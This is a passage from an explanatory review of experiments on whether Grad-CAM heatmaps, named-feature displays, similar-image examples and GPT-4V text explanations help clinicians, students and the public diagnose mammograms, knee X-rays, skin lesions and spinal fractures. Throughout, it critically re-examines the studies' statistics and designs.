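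These rates can't be used to predict those in a screening clinic. Half of the examinations in the Pesapane experiment showed cancer, and the researchers introduced far more errors than a hospital would tolerate. Frequent errors may have kept the radiologists alert. In a clinic where the AI is nearly always right, a doctor might be more likely to follow a rare mistake, with or without a heatmap.

### Students labelling knee X-rays

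Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, avoided the problem of a fixed order by randomly assigning Hungarian high-school students to label knee X-rays with AI first or without it first. Fifty-one students completed both sessions, 28 days apart. The students were 15 to 18 years old and had no medical training, so the results apply more directly to people who label images for training AI than to clinicians.

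Each student decided whether 50 X-rays showed osteoarthritis, in which the joint space narrows and bony spurs form. In the AI session, students first ticked the features they could see, gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the AI's prediction, a confidence score and a Grad-CAM heatmap, and gave a final diagnosis and confidence rating. The AI was ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. The researchers chose the images so that its predictions matched the public dataset's labels on 35 of the 50.

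This procedure shows exactly which answers changed after the AI's output appeared. It doesn't show what the heatmap contributed, because no group saw the prediction without it. The confidence score complicates matters further. The software calculated it from the model's probability of osteoarthritis, p, as follows:

$$\text{displayed confidence}=|2p-1|$$

A probability of 0.6 therefore appeared as 20%. A student could easily have read this as a 20% chance that the AI was right, when the model's estimate was 60%. Baltay and colleagues did not test how the students understood the score. Any change of mind could have come from the prediction, the score, the heatmap or a second look at the X-ray.

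### The same answers scored twice

Whether a changed answer counts as an improvement depends on who decides the correct diagnosis. The researchers first used the public dataset's labels, the same kind the AI had learned from. They then asked a radiologist and two radiology residents to grade the same X-rays without seeing those labels or the AI's predictions.

The panel used the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 (no osteoarthritis) to 4 (severe). Grade 1 means the signs are doubtful, and grades 2 to 4 counted as disease. The researchers had excluded X-rays that the dataset labelled grade 1, but the panel put 23 of the 50 in that grade. That left 27 clear cases, 21 with osteoarthritis and six without.

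| | Readings | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dataset's labels, all 50 X-rays** | 2,550 | 184 | 59 | +4.9 points |
| **Dataset's labels, 23 doubtful X-rays** | 1,173 | 116 | 26 | +7.7 points |
| **Dataset's labels, 27 clear X-rays** | 1,377 | 68 | 33 | +2.5 points |
| **Panel's labels, 27 clear X-rays** | 1,377 | 61 | 40 | +1.5 points |

The AI's output changed about three of the students' answers from wrong to right for every one it changed from right to wrong, according to the dataset's labels. The ratio was only about three to two when the same answers were scored against the panel's labels. Most of the apparent benefit came from doubtful X-rays, where the AI's output led students towards labels that the panel did not accept as clear.

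The smaller gain on the clear X-rays was only just significant when the researchers compared each student's answers before and after seeing the AI's output (p = 0.046). It was not significant in their main comparison, where accuracy was 80.8% in sessions with AI and 78.4% in sessions without it (p = 0.178).

The panel's labels are not necessarily better than the dataset's. The panel members agreed only slightly on the exact grade before they discussed the X-rays (kappa 0.181), and their grades were on average higher than the dataset's. Baltay and colleagues reasonably conclude only that the measured benefit is unstable.

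The answers students recorded before seeing the AI's output also show that agreement with wrong advice is a poor measure of harm. The AI was wrong on six of the clear X-rays, and students ended up agreeing with it in 107 of 306 readings of those X-rays. Baltay and colleagues classify all 107 as over-reliance. But students changed a right answer to a wrong one only 40 times across all the clear X-rays, so in at least 67 of the 107 readings the student must have made the same mistake before seeing the AI's prediction.

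In all six of those errors, the AI missed disease, so there was no false finding for a heatmap to mark. The only possible false alarms were on nine doubtful (grade 1) X-rays that the AI diagnosed as osteoarthritis. These diagnoses were wrong if grade 1 counts as healthy but right if it counts as disease. Students accepted them in 247 of 459 readings (54%).

Students agreed with these nine possible false alarms more often than with the six clear misses (54% against 35%), but this does not show that the heatmaps persuaded them. A doubtful bony spur is hard to dismiss even without AI, and many students may already have diagnosed osteoarthritis. The example does show that a false alarm can be hard to check because the red patch may cover a real feature whose meaning is uncertain even to radiologists.

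### How a heatmap can make a false alarm more convincing

A false alarm often comes from something real in the image. Jean-Philippe Masson, president of the French national federation of radiologists, gives an example in Știrile ProTV's *Studiu*, a Romanian news report on AI in breast screening. The software may detect a change in the breast that is not cancer, such as a place where blood vessels cross.

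A heatmap for that false alarm would probably put a red patch over the crossing. A radiologist looking there would see a small bright spot, as she would if the AI had found a tumour. Without the AI she might have passed over the spot as normal, but now she has to decide whether it is cancer.

In the earlier eye-tracking experiment on chest X-rays, radiologists looked at a nodule 1.3 seconds sooner when a box correctly marked it. A red patch over a harmless structure probably attracts attention too, but there is less evidence on false alarms. *Automation bias in action* (2026) reports the eye movements of ten readers of screening mammograms who received wrong AI prompts. The test included 60 mammograms, 14 of them with false-positive prompts (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*).

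With those prompts, each pause of the readers' eyes lasted 0.54 seconds on average, compared with 0.56 seconds without AI. This gives no sign that false alarms made readers study the images more intently. However, the average length of a pause doesn't show how soon they looked at the suspicious area or how often they returned to it. (Wrong prompts that missed a cancer did far more damage, lowering the readers' median sensitivity from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.)

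We can mostly only infer what happens after the radiologist finds the spot. Her likely mistake is to treat it as independent confirmation of the AI's diagnosis. The model marked it because something there resembles disease, so she should expect it to look suspicious whether or not the patient has cancer.

An invented example shows how large the mistake could be. Suppose the AI raises 100 alarms, of which 30 are cancers and 70 are false. The radiologist finds something suspicious under the red patch in 27 of the cancers (90%) and 56 of the false alarms (80%). When she finds something, the chance of cancer is therefore 27 in 83, or 33%, barely higher than the 30% before she looked.

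Now suppose she forgets that the model chose the spot because it looked suspicious. She knows that a random patch of healthy breast would look suspicious only 10% of the time, so she expects a suspicious spot in only seven of the 70 false alarms. She therefore calculates the chance of cancer as 27 in 34, or 79%. The image and heatmap are the same in both calculations, so her overconfidence comes entirely from ignoring how the model chose the spot.

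Finding a suspicious spot is therefore weak evidence, but examining it closely can still show whether the AI is right. If the radiologist follows the bright lines on either side of the spot and sees that they are vessels, she can dismiss the alarm. The heatmap has then helped by showing her where to look, which may also be why radiologists raised fewer false alarms in the lung-lesion experiment.

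In AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane warns that a saliency map can make a wrong assessment "feel more convincing rather than less". He argues this without measuring it, and in his own experiment radiologists adopted fewer wrong assessments when they had heatmaps. Conti, Capetti and colleagues, including Pesapane, are more cautious in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026). They treat the idea that AI contributes to confirmation bias in breast imaging as a theory that still needs testing.

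Heatmaps reduced errors so much in the mammography experiment that the average probably doesn't hide a harmful effect on false alarms. The altered advice presumably included categories that were too low as well as too high, and heatmaps might have helped with one kind and hurt with the other. But if the two kinds were equally common and equally misleading, each accounted for 63 of the 126 errors without heatmaps. Only 63 errors remained with heatmaps, so errors from categories that were too high could not have increased, even if heatmaps had eliminated every error from categories that were too low. This is some evidence against the pessimistic view, though it applies only to advice that researchers altered by hand.

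In other experiments, heatmaps made radiologists somewhat more likely to accept wrong predictions about lung lesions, but drawn boxes hardly changed how often they accepted false alarms. Neither result shows whether the heatmap or box made radiologists more certain of diagnoses they would have accepted anyway.

Baltay and colleagues recorded each student's confidence before and after the AI's output but did not analyse how it changed after right and wrong predictions. If confidence rose after false alarms, the output as a whole would have made the error more convincing. To find out whether the heatmap was responsible, researchers would have to show some readers the same false alarm without a heatmap, and others the same false alarm with the red patch on an unremarkable part of the image.

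## Explanations of skin-lesion diagnoses for clinicians and the public

A heatmap can show a dermatologist which part of a mole led a model to flag it as suspicious, but she has to guess what about that part mattered. Heatmaps are still common in this field. The systematic review *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* lists 26 papers on skin-cancer AI that used explanations, 17 of which explained the diagnosis with images, most often with Grad-CAM.

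In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) warn that a dermatologist who finds a typical sign of melanoma in the highlighted area will assume that the model relied on it. They therefore built a display that names the sign as well as marking its location.

### Naming the feature as well as marking it

Fourteen dermatologists annotated 3,611 magnified images of biopsy-confirmed melanomas and nevi (harmless moles). They chose the relevant features from a fixed list and outlined each one on the image. Grey patterns, for example, counted towards melanoma, and a single pattern in a single colour counted towards a nevus. The researchers then trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, to detect these features. The network diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two melanoma features.

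Clinicians saw the diagnosis and, for each detected feature, a line of text and a white polygon around the area where the network had found it. The text also stated whether the evidence for the feature was strong or weak. The software made each polygon from a Grad-CAM map by keeping only the highest values. The dermatologists who advised the team had rejected an ordinary heatmap because its colours hid the lesion, so they had to keep switching between the overlay and the original image.

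A plain CAM has one map for the whole diagnosis, but this display had one for each feature. The features also determined the diagnosis, so the text described a real step in the model's decision. During training, a penalty pushed the network's Grad-CAM maps towards the dermatologists' outlines, which made the polygons more likely to fall where a dermatologist would expect. No group saw the text or the polygons alone, so the results below are for both together.

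### Accuracy, confidence and trust

The reader study ran from July to December 2022 with 116 clinicians, including 82 board-certified dermatologists and 33 residents. They diagnosed the same 15 images in each round, including one repeat, with at least two weeks between rounds. They worked unaided in the first round, with the AI's diagnosis in the second, and with both the diagnosis and its explanation in the third.

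| | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Balanced accuracy** | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| **Confidence in own diagnosis (1 to 10)** | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| **Trust in the AI's diagnosis (1 to 10)** | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| **Agreement with the AI** | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| **Agreement with the AI when it was wrong** | 63.0% | 67.9% |

(The averages for confidence and trust are calculated from the published figures for confident and uncertain AI predictions.)

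Seeing the AI's diagnosis raised the clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding the explanation raised it by only another 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.34). With or without the explanation, the clinicians were less accurate than the AI, which was right on about 81% of the images.

Clinicians' confidence and trust both rose significantly when the explanation appeared. Chanda and colleagues report increases of 12% in confidence and 18% in trust, but the averages in the table rose by only about a quarter of a point. The researchers seem to have averaged the percentage change for each reading, which exaggerates the increase. For example, if one clinician's confidence rises from 5 to 10 and another's falls from 10 to 5, the changes of +100% and −50% average +25%, although the clinicians' average confidence is the same as before.

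Agreement with the AI also rose significantly, by 2.4 points. When the AI was wrong, agreement rose by 4.8 points, but this increase was not significant (p = 0.13). If the AI was right 81% of the time, agreement with its correct diagnoses must have risen by about two points. The explanation made clinicians more confident and slightly more willing to agree, but there is no sign that it helped them tell right diagnoses from wrong ones.

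Clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the magnified examination of skin, gained slightly more from the explanation (a correlation of 0.2). This makes sense, because a doctor who doesn't know what a feature looks like can't check whether it is there. However, there is little evidence about clinicians at the extremes of experience. Those who rarely used dermoscopy lost the most accuracy when the explanation appeared, but there were only seven of them, according to Nature Portfolio's *Reporting summary* for the study.

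### Eye movements of 76 dermatologists

The same group later tested a revised display in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025). Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas, while seeing the AI's diagnosis. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same images again, this time also seeing an explanation. Webcams recorded the eye movements of about two thirds of them, and the other 25 wore an eye tracker.

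The new display showed only the explanation in which the network was most confident. The network also now had separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features, so the features no longer determined the diagnosis. This made the network more accurate (86.5% on the internal test images), but it weakened the link between the diagnosis and the explanation on the screen.

Accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with the explanation (p = 0.013), which is less than half an additional correct image per dermatologist. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the explanation helped this time because the AI was better, the display was simpler and the dermatologists didn't have to rate their confidence or trust. These suggestions are reasonable, but the results of the two experiments may be consistent. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between their gains of 0.9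 and 2.8 points about one time in five. The explanation also came in the last round of both experiments, so practice may have contributed.

The eye-tracking data cover 753 readings in each round. The dermatologists agreed with the AI in 644 of them without the explanation and 658 with it. If accuracy in these readings also rose by 2.8 points, they accepted about 17 more of the AI's correct diagnoses and three or four fewer of its wrong ones. This result is slightly better than in the 2022 experiment, but most of the gain in accuracy would still have come from accepting correct diagnoses.

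The researchers measured gaze by counting fixations, which are brief pauses of the eyes on one point.

| Average fixations per image | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Dermatologist agreed with the AI** | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| **Dermatologist disagreed with the AI** | 19.6 | 22.7 |

Dermatologists looked more when they disagreed with the AI, which Chanda and colleagues interpret as deeper engagement with challenging cases. They may have been checking the AI's diagnosis against the image, but disagreements are probably also more common on difficult lesions, which take longer to examine. The extra fixations when the explanation was shown are even less informative, because there was more on the screen to look at.

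When the AI was wrong, the number of fixations did not differ significantly between the rounds, so the eye movements provide no evidence that explanations made dermatologists examine wrong diagnoses more closely. More experienced dermatologists made fewer fixations in both rounds, but explanations did not improve their accuracy more than that of less experienced colleagues. The experiment found a gain in accuracy but did not measure confidence or trust.

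### Four displays tested on the public

Neither experiment tested an ordinary Grad-CAM heatmap. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, did so with 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians, who are generalists and not skin specialists. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays:

- the AI's prediction and its confidence
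- the prediction with a Grad-CAM heatmap
- the prediction with three similar images that had the same diagnosis
- the prediction with a short written explanation from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4

The researchers used their own model to make the diagnosis and then prompted GPT-4V to explain the reasons for it, so GPT-4V also generated reasons for the wrong diagnoses.

After a short lesson, members of the public judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma or a nevus. The AI, a vision transformer, classified 10 of the 12 correctly. Its help raised their average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The next table shows how much accuracy changed with each display.

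| Change in accuracy | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prediction alone** | +4.8 points | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| **Grad-CAM** | +5.5 points | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| **Similar images** | +6.3 points | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| **Written explanation** | +7.7 points | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Grad-CAM had almost the same effect as the prediction alone. The written explanation had the largest effect in both directions, and when the AI was wrong it did significantly more harm than the prediction alone (p = 0.035). In one case, the AI mistook an unusual nevus for melanoma, and the written explanation cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves, which is a recognised warning sign but also occurs in some harmless moles.

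People also followed the text explanations when they were poor. Three dermatologists had rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI's prediction was correct but its explanation was rated low, people's accuracy improved by 11.7 points more with text than with Grad-CAM. If people had been using the explanations to check the AI, poor ones should have made them doubt it more.

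### Why deference can raise accuracy

People who can't tell a right prediction from a wrong one can still benefit from a good AI. When there are only two possible answers, exactly one side is right in every disagreement. If a person switches to the AI's answer in a fixed share of disagreements, the average gain is:

$$\text{gain}=s\,(q-a)$$

Here a is the person's own accuracy, q is the AI's accuracy, and s is the share of disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's diagnosis. For the public, q − a is 83.3% − 69.7%, or 13.6 points. Even without any skill at checking the AI's diagnosis, people would get the 4.8-point gain seen with the prediction alone by switching in 35% of disagreements, and the 7.7-point gain seen with text by switching in 57%.

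The same display might leave an expert's accuracy unchanged. If she is as accurate as the AI, q − a is zero, and switching more often only changes which images she gets wrong. If the AI is more accurate, her accuracy can still stay the same when the explanation doesn't lead her to switch. The 2022 melanoma experiment was closer to this second case. The clinicians could have gained a lot by following the AI, but the explanation increased their agreement with it by only 2.4 points.

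How much deferring to the AI helps depends on how often it is right. Based on the figures for the public, people would do better with written explanations than with the prediction alone if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. Below that, the extra harm from explanations when the AI was wrong would outweigh their extra benefit when it was right.

### Physicians with a much harder task

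The physicians typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, and auto-complete suggested matching names from 445 skin diseases. Most of the 12 images showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease and a rare skin lymphoma, and the rest were drawn from 30 other conditions. The AI was correct about 79% of the time. Without it, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct in 11.5% of cases, and at least one of their diagnoses was correct in 16.1%.

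The AI raised the accuracy of physicians' first-choice diagnoses by 21.5 percentage points and the share of cases in which their list included the correct diagnosis by 43.5 points. Many physicians probably added the AI's diagnosis to their list but kept their own at the top. Their first choice was still right in only about a third of cases, and they would have done far better by copying the AI's diagnosis.

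First-choice accuracy improved most with the prediction alone (25.8 points) and least with written explanations (17.7 points). This matches reports that clinicians did best without an explanation, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.27). The effect of written explanations could plausibly have been from 21 points worse than the prediction alone to 4 points better. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think explanations helped the physicians' accuracy, but it doesn't establish that they harmed it.

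Physicians' confidence rose significantly only with Grad-CAM and with written explanations, by about three points each, although written explanations improved accuracy least. But physicians' confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy when they had written explanations than when they had no AI (0.49 compared with 0.08), so the extra confidence was at least partly justified.

With every display, wrong AI predictions changed the physicians' accuracy by at most about two points, and none of the changes was significant. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise helped them resist the AI's errors. But the physicians started at only 11.5% accuracy, so it could not fall much. A physician who wrongly diagnosed psoriasis, then switched to eczema because the AI wrongly suggested it, would have followed the AI's error without becoming less accurate. Members of the public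 started at about 70%, so the same behaviour would have made many of their correct answers wrong.

### Expertise or the task

The difficulty of the task could therefore explain much of the difference between the two groups. The groups also used different AI models, and GPT-4V wrote its explanations for lay readers in one experiment and for medical readers in the other. To separate the effect of expertise from that of the task, Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The share of "deferential" participants was about seven percentage points higher among the students than among the physicians (p = 0.037).

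This comparison is useful because both groups did the same task, but the measure of deference is poor. A participant counted as deferential if her final answers were correct only on images that the AI also got right. Someone who ignored the AI but didn't recognise the diseases would often meet this definition. If her accuracy was 11.5% and the AI got two or three images wrong, she would get all of those images wrong about three times in four. If the AI got two images wrong, a member of the public who ignored it and was right 70% of the time would get both wrong only 9% of the time.

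The students may have followed the AI more readily, or they may have known fewer of the diseases. Expertise probably protects somewhat, since a doctor who recognises a disease has a reason to overrule the AI. But the experiment can't show how much of the contrast with the public was due to expertise. Measuring that would require physicians and members of the public to diagnose the same lesions with the same displays.

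### Seeing the AI before or after a first judgement

Xu and colleagues also varied when the AI's output appeared. Half of the groups gave a diagnosis, saw the output and then answered again. The others saw the output from the start and reconsidered their answer after it disappeared. The timing of the prediction changed along with that of the explanation, so the experiment does not show what happens when only the explanation comes early.

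Final accuracy was almost the same in either order, differing by half a point among the public (p = 0.65) and two points among the physicians (p = 0.57). The evidence for greater reliance is that the share of deferential participants among the public was on average 8.4 points higher when the AI came first. This difference was not significant after the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

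Among the physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with written explanations. But the 153 physicians were divided among eight groups of about 19 each, so this is a difference of three or four people. It also relies on the same doubtful measure of deference.

The results are weaker than the "clear evidence" Xu and colleagues claim for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's output. An early suggestion may well anchor a doctor's judgement, and deciding first takes little extra effort. But the nearly equal final accuracy does not suggest that deciding first prevents many errors, and in the mammography experiment, wrong advice misled radiologists almost as often when they had read the images first.

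## Colour, detail and opposing maps in spinal fracture diagnosis

Most experiments on heatmaps test whether showing a map helps, without comparing different designs. In *Evidence-based XAI* (2024), Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues tested which kind of map helps most. They varied the map's level of detail and the meaning of its colours while doctors looked for fractures of the thoracolumbar spine (the middle and lower back) on X-rays. Several of the same researchers later tested a bigger change, showing doctors one map of the evidence for a fracture and another of the evidence against it.

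### Two levels of detail and two colour schemes

The X-rays came from 151 trauma patients in Milan. The researchers cropped them into 630 images, 302 of which showed a fracture. Three spine surgeons labelled the images with the help of CT and MRI scans, and the researchers trained ResNeXt-50, a convolutional network, on 80% of the images.

The maps were Grad-CAMs, which can be made from any convolutional layer, though most researchers use the last one. Famiglini and colleagues made coarse maps from the last block of layers and detailed maps from the block before it, which has a finer grid. Pe and colleagues found that similar detailed maps marked many small spots, while coarse ones marked a few broad areas.

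The extra detail may make the maps less faithful. Averaging the gradients loses no information at the last block of ResNeXt-50, but at the earlier block it can shift the highlighting to the wrong place. HiResCAM was designed to avoid this flaw.

The usual colours run from blue to red whatever the AI's diagnosis. In the alternative scheme, which the researchers call semantic, the map is red if the AI found a fracture and blue if it did not, with deeper shades for more important areas. A doctor in an earlier study suggested this because the usual colours don't show at a glance which diagnosis the AI made.

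Eight spine surgeons and eight musculoskeletal radiologists each assessed 18 X-rays of medium to high difficulty. One group saw maps only in the usual colours and the other only in semantic colours. Everyone saw detailed maps for nine X-rays and coarse maps for the other nine. They could slide the map across the X-ray to compare the two. They then gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence, the difficulty of the case and the usefulness of the map from 1 to 4.

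The researchers don't report how often the AI was right on these 18 X-rays. Pe and colleagues report a test accuracy of 76.9% for a ResNeXt-50 trained on the same images. The AI's accuracy may well have been lower on the 18 X-rays, which were chosen partly for their difficulty.

The order of steps is also unclear. In the main description, the doctors saw the AI's answer and the map from the start, but in the caption of the workflow diagram, they made an initial diagnosis before seeing the map. The reported total of 576 evaluations is twice 16 × 18, which would fit two diagnoses per case. Either way, the published comparisons are only between kinds of map, with no control in which doctors saw the prediction alone.

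### Detail for experts and familiar colours for beginners

The next table shows the differences in the doctors' accuracy. The p-values allow for the 18 comparisons that the researchers made.

| | Detailed maps, compared with coarse | Usual colours, compared with semantic |
|---|---|---|
| **All doctors and cases** | +4.1 points (p = 0.044) | +4.9 points (p = 0.001) |
| **Up to 5 years' experience** | +1.3 points (p = 0.672) | +9.7 points (p = 0.004) |
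| **Over 5 years' experience** | +6.9 points (p = 0.037) | +4.1 points (p = 0.176) |
| **Easier cases** | +7.0 points (p = 0.004) | +4.0 points (p = 0.073) |
| **Harder cases** | −1.9 points (p = 0.672) | +10.3 points (p = 0.010) |
| **AI answered "fracture"** | +13.4 points (p = 0.001) | +5.5 points (p = 0.027) |
| **AI answered "no fracture"** | −5.9 points (p = 0.073) | +8.4 points (p = 0.009) |

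More experienced doctors did better with detailed maps, and less experienced doctors did better with the usual colours. Famiglini and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors know what the small landmarks on a detailed map mean, while a broad area to search helps beginners just as much.

One example is a Chance fracture, a rare break that runs through a vertebra from front to back. The detailed map marked a telltale bend at the front edge. The coarse map mainly marked the bony spine at the back of the vertebra, which this type of fracture does not involve. Both maps missed the break through the pedicles, the short bridges of bone behind the vertebral body, but a surgeon who noticed the bend might have worked out the rest.

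Detail in the maps helped only when the AI answered "fracture", which makes sense because only a fracture gives the map a precise spot to mark. It helped on the easier cases but not on the harder ones, where doctors most need help.

The researchers think the usual colours did better because doctors were used to them. Familiarity could matter, since a doctor who has learned that blue means "unimportant" has to unlearn that to read a blue map as "no fracture". But doctors with the usual colours also read the AI's answer as text, while those with semantic colours had to infer it from the colour of the map. The written answer alone might explain why the usual colours did better.

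*See What I Mean?* (2025) gives some further reason to doubt that colour matters much in itself. It compared heatmaps in three colour scales among 455 people and found that they performed similarly with all three. People with impaired vision were less confident, and a scale designed to be accessible sometimes lowered their confidence further. However, the experiment was not about diagnosis, and none of its scales used colour to show the AI's answer.

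Doctors were more confident with detailed maps, but the difference was significant only among those who saw semantic colours. Doctors who saw the usual colours rated the detailed maps slightly more useful, while those who saw semantic colours rated the coarse ones more useful, but both differences were within the margin of error. Doctors also rated the AI's support as more useful when its answer was right. This could mean that they noticed the errors, or only that they disliked being contradicted. Famiglini and colleagues do not break down confidence or usefulness by experience or difficulty.

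### Four readings between experts and beginners

The subgroup results depend on very few diagnoses. The published percentages are consistent with eight doctors in each experience group. On that assumption, the experienced doctors got five more of 72 readings right with detailed maps than with coarse ones, and the less experienced doctors got one more. With the usual colours, the less experienced doctors got seven more of 72 readings right, and the experienced doctors got three more. Each contrast between the two groups is therefore a difference of four readings, and the researchers did not test whether the groups differed.

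The comparison of detailed and coarse maps is also weak because the two kinds appeared on different X-rays. The researchers found no significant difference in how difficult the doctors rated the two sets (p = 0.175), and concluded that any difference in accuracy must come from the maps. But with only nine X-rays in each set, a noticeable difference in difficulty may not be statistically significant, and the doctors rated difficulty while viewing the maps. A single difficult fracture among the nine X-rays with coarse maps could have led the experienced doctors to get all five readings wrong.

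In the colour comparison, different doctors read the same X-rays with each colour scheme. If the less experienced doctors were split evenly, only four used each scheme, so one weak reader could account for most of the seven readings.

The p-values make the results look more certain than they are. The researchers repeated the 16 doctors' accuracy scores to make samples of 100, then drew from these samples at random to see how much the difference varied. A difference calculated from 100 repeated scores varies less than one calculated from 16 real scores, so the method understates the role of chance. For easier cases, it gives a 95% confidence interval of 9.1 to 9.2 points, although the observed difference was 7.0 points. A conventional t-test based on the published effect sizes would put the overall p-value for colour at about 0.06, not 0.001, and the p-value for less experienced doctors at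 about 0.14, not 0.004.

The published overall advantage of the usual colours, 4.9 points, also doesn't fit the figures for detailed and coarse maps. The advantage was 8.3 points on X-rays with detailed maps and 5.6 points on those with coarse maps. Every X-ray had one or the other, so the overall advantage should lie between these values, at about 7 points.

The findings may still be right. The 13.4-point advantage of detailed maps when the AI answered "fracture" is large and has a sensible explanation, though it probably comes from only four or five X-rays with each kind of map. Famiglini and colleagues warn that the best layer will vary with the task and the network. Their results give developers good reason to test maps from more than one layer, but are too weak to justify giving residents and experts different displays.

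Pe and colleagues compared both kinds of map with radiologists' markings of the fractures. The coarse maps covered 26.8% of the marked area on average and the detailed ones only 4.7%, which complicates the case for detail. But a broad patch will cover more of any target by chance, and a surgeon may need only a few well-placed spots. Still, the two illustrated fractures, which one of the researchers chose, may not be typical.

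The group's earlier experiments on the same task gave encouraging results for maps in general. In a 2022 pilot with seven doctors, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues found that accuracy rose significantly with the AI's support and maps, although the doctors did not rate the maps as significantly useful. *Color Shadows 2* (2023) also reports a positive effect. These results are more favourable than those in Müller's review, in which maps usually did not improve medical diagnoses.

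### One map for a fracture and one against it

Even a detailed map in familiar colours shows only the evidence for the AI's own answer. Federico Cabitza's group in Milan calls the usual design, in which the AI gives one answer and justifies it, "oracular". In what the group calls the "judicial" design, the doctor instead sees an explanation for each possible diagnosis, with no recommendation, and decides between them as a judge would.

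The idea is an example of what the group calls frictional AI, which is designed to make advice harder to accept without thinking. *How to Explain in XAI?* (Fregosi, 2025) describes the two explanations as deliberately persuasive and not necessarily factual, like the speeches of opposing lawyers.

Pe and colleagues built the pairs of maps in three ways.

A single ResNeXt-50 has one output for "fracture" and one for "no fracture", and the software computes a map for each. The researchers chose HiResCAM to compute the maps after comparing five methods. The two maps did not overlap. This is expected, because the network's probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so training tends to push the two outputs' weights in opposite directions. The second map is then roughly the first with its signs reversed, and shows the negative evidence that an ordinary map leaves out.

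The researchers trained one network to miss as few fractures as possible and another to raise few false alarms. The first supplies the map for a fracture and the second supplies the map against it. On the validation images, the first network found every fracture but also reported fractures in 48% of the healthy images. The second correctly identified 83% of the healthy images but missed 30% of the fractures.

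**The generative model** uses autoencoders (networks that compress their input and then build an output from it) trained to imitate the single model's maps. One autoencoder produces the map for a fracture, and another produces the map against it. They imitated the maps almost perfectly on the training images but less closely on new ones. Their maps are less directly connected to the diagnosis than ordinary CAMs, because they are not computed directly from a class score.

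Four radiologists, two of them residents, then marked where they saw the fracture on 27 X-rays, and an algorithm merged their markings into one outline. The table shows how much of that outline each coarse map covered. A good map for a fracture should cover a lot of the outline, and a good map against a fracture should cover little of it.

| | Outline covered by the map for a fracture | Outline covered by the map against it |
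|---|---|---|
| **One model** | 26.8% | 13.2% |
| **Two models** | 25.1% | 10.7% |
| **Generative model** | 31.5% | 7.3% |

The generative model did best on both measures, but the outlines are a poor standard because the four radiologists hardly agreed on where the fractures were (a kappa of 0.025). They could not adjust the brightness or contrast, and some of the images were blurred. Pe and colleagues infer that maps need not match human opinion to be useful, but such low agreement could equally mean that the task was too crude to test the maps. All 27 X-rays showed a fracture, so the comparison did not cover healthy patients, and the radiologists never used the maps to make a diagnosis.

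### The test with 16 specialists

In *From Oracular to Judicial*, Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) tested opposing maps on diagnoses. Eight spine surgeons and eight musculoskeletal radiologists read 18 X-rays chosen for their difficulty. These numbers match those of the 2024 experiment, so the two may share some doctors or images. Each doctor first recorded a diagnosis and a confidence rating from the X-ray alone, then could revise both after seeing the two maps.

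The main aim was to check that withholding a recommendation did no harm. Fregosi, a member of the team, reports that overall accuracy with the maps was not inferior to unaided accuracy. Among experienced doctors, it improved by about one standard deviation (p = 0.045). The confidence interval for this improvement, 0.50 to 1.47, would normally come with a much smaller p-value, so at least one of these figures is doubtful. Cabitza and colleagues link the improvement to complex cases. They also report an overall increase in accuracy of 0.24, but do not say whether this means 24 percentage points or a standardised effect, which would be much smaller.

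Confidence also rose, especially in complex cases. Fregosi writes that 57% of participants rated the support as useful, significantly more than half (p = 0.015). Nine of 16 doctors would not be significantly more than half, so the figure presumably refers to ratings across all 288 readings. If so, the doctors found the maps unhelpful in about 43% of readings.

Less experienced doctors became slightly more confident but not significantly more accurate. The researchers suggest that weighing two explanations may have overloaded them. This is plausible for beginners who struggle to interpret even one map, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result. The less experienced doctors' ratings of the maps' usefulness were not significantly lower than those of their more experienced colleagues (p = 0.32).

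In *Never tell me the odds*, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) found almost the reverse when they gave 16 orthopaedists example cases for each possible diagnosis instead of maps. Accuracy did not improve notably, but the less experienced doctors in particular found the support beneficial. The groups in both studies were too small to show reliably who should see opposing explanations.

All 16 doctors in the 2025 test went through the same two steps, so some of the gain could have come from a second look at the X-ray rather than from the maps. Experienced doctors might well benefit more from a second look, because they know what to check.

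### Whether the second map answers the first

A single map can only support the answer the AI has already given. Opposing maps remove that restriction, which should help most when the AI misses a fracture. An ordinary map for "no fracture" marks healthy-looking bone, whereas the opposing map marks whatever looked most like a break, which may be the break itself.

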